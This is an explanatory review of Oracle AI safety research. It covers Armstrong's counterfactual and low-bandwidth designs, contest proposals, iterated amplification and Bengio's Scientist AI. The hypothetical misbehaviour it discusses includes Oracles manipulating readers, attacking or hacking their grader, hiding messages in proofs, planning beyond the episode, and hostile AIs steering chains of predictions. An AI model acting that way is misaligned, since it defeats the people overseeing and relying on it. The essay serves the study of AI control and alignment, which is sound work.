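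In his crime-prediction entry for the low-bandwidth Oracle, Dai proposes asking where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The Oracle answers with a point on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search it, and the reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover. Dai described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state". The question is close to top answer preserving, since most of the evidence already exists when the Oracle answers. But coordinates accurate to ten metres carry about 42 bits, so the list of possible answers is too long for people to check each one, and they would have to trust the format instead.

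William_S proposed using an Oracle to criticise plans for building a safe AI. People list possible lines of criticism, and the Oracle picks one. They pick another at random, spend the same amount of time on both, and reward the Oracle if its choice was more useful. Finding a fatal flaw counts as very useful. The Oracle only chooses what people think about, so a bad answer mostly wastes their time. However, it cannot choose a line of criticism that nobody has listed, even if that line would expose a fatal flaw. Another entrant with a similar idea conceded that the idea would reward apparent insight instead of actual insight, and Armstrong agreed that this would remain a problem until people could measure actual insight.

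A list can also contain answers that are harmless to read but dangerous to follow. In another entry, Dai proposed that the Oracle pick the course of action with the best consequences. A commenter objected that if one option would stop a hostile AI from arising, the Oracle might recommend a different one, because the hostile AI could give it the maximum reward.

### Combining Oracles with iterated amplification

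Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, won $50 for proposing to use Oracles for iterated amplification, a scheme associated with Christiano. In this scheme, a person answers hard questions with an AI's help, and the AI learns to produce the improved answers by itself. It then helps the person with harder questions.

In Hubinger's version, after an erasure a person answers the original question and may consult the Oracle about other, smaller questions. An automated system then compares the two answers. The Oracle's loss, a score that training tries to make small, is

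*d*(H(Q | M), M(Q))

where M(Q) is the Oracle's answer to question Q, H(Q | M) is the person's answer with the Oracle's help, and *d* is the distance between them. The Oracle would thus predict the work of a person with an Oracle, which could be better than anything the person would do alone.

Dai worried that the Oracle might answer the smaller questions in a way that made the person's final answer easier to predict. Another commenter gave an extreme case in which every answer is an argument that convinces the person to repeat it, which makes the Oracle's prediction perfect.

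Hubinger suggested giving rewards only when all the smaller answers are erased too. With ten smaller questions, that would almost never happen. Dai pointed out that people would also have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand, and that the tree grows exponentially.

Christiano, who also won $50, thought the discussion relied on the wrong kind of argument. People assumed that because manipulation does not help an Oracle earn reward, the Oracle will not manipulate. He wanted them to "reason from selection" instead, by showing that a model with the desired property exists and that training will find it.

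One of Hubinger's attempted repairs illustrates the difference. To stop Oracles from cooperating, he subtracted the average loss on the other questions from each Oracle's loss, so that they could not all gain together. He then noticed that the subtracted amount does not depend on the answer being trained. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model in small steps that reduce its loss, and those steps would therefore be the same with or without the repair. The repair would matter to an Oracle that already maximised its reward, but it would not help to produce such an Oracle.

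### How much useful work is left?

Armstrong wrote in *Contest* that people could get "a surprising amount of good work" out of the two designs. The entries proposed a variety of uses, but the restrictions rule out much of what people would naturally ask. In the comments on *Contest*, he told one entrant that questions such as which global risk is neglected would not work for a low-bandwidth Oracle without a list of possible answers. A counterfactual Oracle might be able to answer modified versions, but he thought unrestricted answers to them would be highly dangerous.

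Mathematical proofs are among the most promising uses, because a simple program can check them. If the program checks a proof before anyone reads it, the Oracle can receive its reward and end its episode every time, without erasures. A valid proof could still hide a message in unnecessary steps, as Armstrong pointed out, but an Oracle that cared only about that reward would have no reason to include one.

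Predicting human work is harder. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with papers people published in 2026. The ideas in the proposals matched those in the papers only 18% as well as the papers' ideas matched one another. The proposals overlapped with the papers much more on problems and motivations than on concrete methods. Some of the models were small, and their task was to propose research, not to predict papers, so an Oracle built for prediction might do considerably better.

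Some work is also much easier to predict than other work. A smaller test, *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026), gave seven models the main findings of four AI safety papers and asked them to guess the other experiments. Together, the models guessed all eight hidden results of one paper but only two of another's seven. If the least predictable research is often the most valuable, an Oracle would save less time than the number of correct predictions suggests.

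Choosing between projects demands less of an Oracle, but current models are not very good at that either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose one AI safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The test measures agreement with experts, not which projects would succeed, so a low-bandwidth Oracle trained on real results could in principle do better than the experts. But in Armstrong's funding scheme, each result takes a year and two funded projects, so the Oracle would need to be good at judging research from the start.

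## Which problems remain, and how do newer designs address them?

Both of Armstrong and O'Rorke's designs need an Oracle that aims only to maximize its reward for the current question. Designers can specify such a reward, but a model trained on it may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. This is called the inner alignment problem. Even if a model forecasts rainfall accurately ten thousand times, its designers can't tell from the scores whether it aims for accurate forecasts or for a high number in the grader's memory.

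In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai lists inner alignment among several problems that erasure does not solve. He says the Oracle paper "seems wrong or misleading" when it calls its designs "both safe and useful". He worries that if an Oracle expects a hostile AI or government to take over its reward signal, its best answer is whatever the new owner would reward. He also worries that if an Oracle cannot predict a person exactly, its approximation might behave like a human with different values. Dai notes that these problems are not specific to counterfactual Oracles, so they count against calling the designs "safe" more than against the counterfactual design in particular.

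### Would the Oracle attack its grader?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected in the comments that a physical machine produces an Oracle's score, and a superintelligence might find a way to change that output. He thought that making the grader very hard to hack would repeat the problem of boxing, because people would still be running a system that is "looking for ways to hurt you". Dai asked whether the risk wasn't at least much smaller when a simple program compares a stored answer with an independent label.

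Another commenter replied that gradient descent does not optimise for attacks on the grader. An Oracle that hacked its way to a perfect score would stop changing, but so would one that tampered with its training in any other way. The commenter therefore considered Turner's objection a question of inner alignment.

Dai then compared two models that training might produce. One tries to make its answer match the label, and the other tries to lower the number that the grader records. They behave identically until one gets a chance to corrupt the grader. At first Dai thought the matching model would answer Turner's objection, but he noticed that it could also succeed by breaking out and changing the label. The design instead needs a model that reduces its loss while reasoning as if it could not affect the label, even when it could, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

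The reply to Turner gives a reason to expect that training won't teach an Oracle to attack its grader. It doesn't show that training would remove a tendency to attack that arose in some other way. The grader still needs to be secure, because a successful attack would protect the tendency that produced it.

A similar dispute concerns Oracles that plan beyond the current episode. One commenter imagined a training program that keeps a model after every success and scrambles it after every failure. Eventually, the surviving model will be one that keeps succeeding, perhaps by arranging easier questions for itself, even though the program evaluates only one episode at a time. The commenter later agreed that this argument does not apply to gradient descent, but thought it might apply to evolutionary methods. Hubinger still worried that training might more easily find models with goals beyond the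 current episode, even if nothing rewards those goals. Dai expected gradient descent to keep weakening such goals, because they make the model perform somewhat worse on the current question.

### Which world does the Oracle learn to predict?

A model that learns from historical records never sees a case in which its own prediction changed the outcome. It could learn to predict what happens if people see its answer or what happens if they don't, and the records would fit both. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes argue that a counterfactual Oracle's safety depends on which of these the model has learned.

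Erasure helps here because only the erased episodes count, and a model that took readers into account would make worse predictions in them, even though people read nearly all of the Oracle's answers. However, a model can predict a world where nobody reads its answer and still choose that answer for its effect on the real world. Rubi and Johannes compare this to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight and may pick an answer to impress friends, even though the question is about fiction. They want an Oracle to be "consequence-blind", meaning it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world.

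Rubi and Johannes also consider other worlds that an Oracle could predict. In a world where only this Oracle did not exist, people would have a reason to build another one and ask it the same question. A world where nobody could build any Oracle avoids that problem, but it is so unlike the real world that some predictions about it would be of little use. For example, people there might still produce good research on AI alignment, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train an Oracle to predict such a world either, because designers cannot randomly move a few questions into a world without Oracles. Rubi and Johannes conclude that some versions nobody knows how to build would be safer than the ones people can build.

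### Can Oracles influence one another?

A LessWrong user called cousin_it found a different weakness while entering Armstrong's contest. The entry asked a counterfactual Oracle to predict a message. If the answer is erased, people spend a week observing the world and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. Otherwise, they can read the prediction immediately.

Such Oracles can become dangerous when people use them repeatedly. Suppose that on 1 March someone asks for the message of 8 March. In the world where that answer is erased, the people writing on 8 March may have read a prediction of the message of 15 March, whose writers may have read one from 22 March. If a hostile AI takes power in June, it can write that week's message to influence the previous week's, and so on back to the answer read on 1 March. The people who read that answer would then be following advice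 that makes the AI's rise more likely. This can happen even if no Oracle in the chain is hostile and each accurately predicts the message it was asked for.

Relying on Oracles for AI safety could make this worse, as cousin_it pointed out. The predictions come from worlds where the Oracle stayed silent, and if safety work depends on Oracles, a hostile AI is more likely to appear in those worlds. Dai replied that the hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to help itself in a different one, where no erasure occurred. An AI that cared only about its own world would have no reason to do this.

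The discussion led to a remedy in which people stop using Oracles for *N* days whenever an Oracle that predicts *N* days ahead has an erasure. The writers on 8 March will then have read no predictions during the week, so a message from June cannot reach them. A hostile AI that arose within that week could still write the message itself. "Erasure insurance" could compensate people who lost access during the pause.

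The pause could make the Oracle unavailable most of the time. Suppose people ask ten questions a day about events 30 days away, with a 1% chance of erasure each time. They would get about ten days of use before each 30-day pause, so they could use the Oracle only a quarter of the time. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, they could use it about three-quarters of the time, but it would get far fewer scores to learn from. The pause would also have to apply to every organisation's Oracles, since a message can travel through any of them.

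Ordinary forecasts have a related problem even without a hostile AI. Rubi and Johannes argue that separate counterfactual Oracles can settle on a self-fulfilling answer, because each must account for the others' public forecasts. If one Oracle publishes a forecast of *x* for the fictional company in Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment, the other should predict 4.2 + 0.6*x*. The two forecasts are consistent only when both are 10.5, which is the self-confirming prediction that the design was meant to avoid.

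### What should an Oracle tell people who will read its answer?

Even a counterfactual Oracle with the right aim and no rivals describes a world in which nobody read its answer. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, makes this criticism in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. He prefers forecasts that stay correct after publication, but a question may have several such forecasts.

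In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 discourages everyone enough to make 0.1 correct, while announcing 0.9 attracts enough money and effort to make 0.9 correct. Announcing 0.8 would also make itself correct, but only precariously. The Oracle's choice among these numbers therefore changes the startup's chance of success, and the founder's question gives no basis for making that choice.

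Heitzig proposes that the Oracle report a set of probabilities, using a rule that its designers choose in advance. Let *f*(*C*) be the probability of success if the Oracle announces the set *C*. The answer is the smallest set for which

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }

The answer is a set of values, and a reader can act on any part of it and still get a result within the set. Every value in the set must also be the result of acting on some part of it.

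To find the set, the Oracle starts with what would happen if it gave no answer. In Heitzig's worked example, the startup would have a 0.4 chance, so 0.4 goes into the set. Announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to about 0.31, so the Oracle adds that too. It keeps adding the results of announcing each part of the set, and the finished set covers roughly 0.10 to 0.26, with a few scattered values up to 0.4. The set contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the process starts at 0.4 and moves down towards 0.1. Heitzig also gives a version that includes every self-fulfilling value, which produces the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

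The wide range tells the founder very little, and the narrow one leaves out the outcome she would most like to bring about. The narrow range also depends heavily on the starting point. If the startup's chance without an answer were slightly above 0.8, the process would lead up towards 0.9. The rule takes the choice away from the Oracle, as Heitzig intended, but the Oracle still has to estimate how people would react to many sets it never announces, and nobody will observe those reactions. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

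### From unread answers to the effects of reading

Other researchers adopted the idea of scoring unread answers soon after Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) credits the 2012 FHI paper with the idea of a pure question-answering system, and presents the counterfactual Oracle as a way to remove such a system's incentive to influence the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* says similar solutions should work for incentive problems in many other contexts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), on the risks of using predictive models, cites Armstrong and O'Rorke along with Dai's post.

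The idea then reached Scientist AI, a design for a predictor without goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the research on it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. Heitzig's criticism fits only part of this work, because the proposals ask different questions:

- *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows questions that assume the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. It cites Armstrong and O'Rorke for the problems this avoids. A second copy of the AI can then judge whether showing people the answer would cause harm.
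- Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, also credit Armstrong and O'Rorke, but their training question is how likely an event would be "if you were to output *q*", for different values of *q*. The model therefore has to predict the effect of giving an answer.
- Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also have the model predict the effects of releasing a specified answer. Separate code then chooses which answer to release.

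Heitzig groups the proposal by Fornasiere and colleagues with those that assume the answer is deleted, but their question assumes that it is not. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to this question is still an open problem.

If several answers would remain correct after release, Bengio and colleagues let the separate code choose between them by criteria that people have written and can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig offers his rule as another criterion for this step. Choosing the safer answer seems sensible, but it means the complete system steers the world, even if the predictor inside it does not.

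### How does Scientist AI avoid containing a hostile mind?

Bengio and colleagues say earlier Oracle research, including "Thinking Inside the Box", tried to get a disinterested Oracle by "containing a fully-formed superintelligence". They propose to "train the AI within the box", so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. This fairly describes the 2012 paper's chapters on confinement but leaves out the half on motivation, though that half contains much less about how to train an AI that has no reason to escape.

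The central part of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Its training data separate facts, such as measurements and proven theorems, from claims. Most other text is labeled only as something a certain person said. The Predictor then has to explain why people said what they did, which often means working out whether it was true. LawZero hopes this will keep the Predictor from copying the goals and deceptions found in human writing.

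The main safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that the effects of a model's deployed answers never influence its training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction correct. Training that rewarded the player for accuracy after the match would encourage this. Scientist AI instead trains on a fixed set of records, and its designers must not choose between versions of the model by how well each version's released predictions turned out.

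Bengio and colleagues formally define consequence invariance by exchanging two possible futures that share a past and are equally likely under the model's initial assumptions. If training would favour a model for bringing about one of these futures, exchanging them would change which model it favours. Consequence-invariant training must treat the original and exchanged models alike.

They illustrate this with a number that moves left or right along a line, where the Predictor's published forecasts affect the odds of each step. An invariant Predictor cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, since any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5 at the mirrored position. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is limited by which symmetries are available.

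Erasure cuts off the same feedback at a different point. The network in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) kept learning from new outcomes, but only in episodes where nobody saw its prediction. Scientist AI doesn't need to hide any answers, because the outcomes of released answers don't enter the current training run, though they can enter the records for a later run as ordinary observations. The counterfactual Oracle can therefore adjust to a changing world sooner, while Scientist AI can predict what will happen if people read its answer. To learn these effects, the Predictor would train on hypothetical questions and perhaps on small experiments in which published predictions change the outcome.

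### What does the safety theorem prove?

A second safeguard, the guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause a specified kind of harm. If the estimated increase in risk is too high, the system withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would still raise the risk of that harm above a chosen limit, even with the guardrail in place. Their theorem says that at any point in training,

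P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialised Predictors with about the same training loss. *C* is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is only a few lines long. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that *C* and *R* are small, and neither can be calculated directly in practice. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 safety-critical replies to each, so the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that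 made them all would be 10^−20,000.

That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. A hidden goal would make them occur together. Bengio and colleagues answer that a Predictor with such a goal would still need a rare pattern of errors, and that under consequence invariance, training does not directly favor that pattern. This is convincing for random networks, but less so for highly capable ones. A network that predicts people well has to represent plans and goals, and might use those representations to pursue a goal of its own. The theorem does not establish whether such networks are rare among accurate ones, so much of the inner alignment problem is now the question of how large *C* and *R* are. Experiments could show that a proposed value of *R* is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that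 the value is right.

The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so both the guardrail and the definition of a dangerous Predictor could miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. The argument assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer the result, and that many individually acceptable answers will not add up to an unacceptable risk. It covers a single Predictor and leaves several interacting ones to future work, so the problem of Oracles influencing one another remains. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the result does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

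### What do critics say?

The more detailed criticisms concern earlier versions of the proposal. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines a 2025 result by Bengio and colleagues that limits the probability of harm, provided that one of the AI's candidate theories describes the world correctly. The critique argues that checking this condition would require much of the knowledge that the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The 2026 paper still assumes that a correct model is among the candidates, although its safety theorem concerns agreement with the ideal reasoner rather than with the world. The critique also argues that no theorem about training can stop people from building an agent around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent.

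*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the answers themselves could be unsafe. Someone who asks how to cure cancer might get a plan that includes building an agent to do it. The guardrail partly addresses this, since it could withhold such a plan if the Predictor recognised the danger. The post also argues that an AI cannot learn cause and effect without acting, so Scientist AI would fall behind systems that can run experiments. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they describe causes. Records of past experiments would also help, though an AI that cannot choose the next experiment may still learn more slowly.

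That matters if other companies keep building agents. Introducing an interview with Bengio, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports critics' concern that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because leading systems are advancing quickly and are so expensive to match. He says the demand for agents was, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI. Bengio now believes he can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the 2026 theorem does not extend to such an agent.
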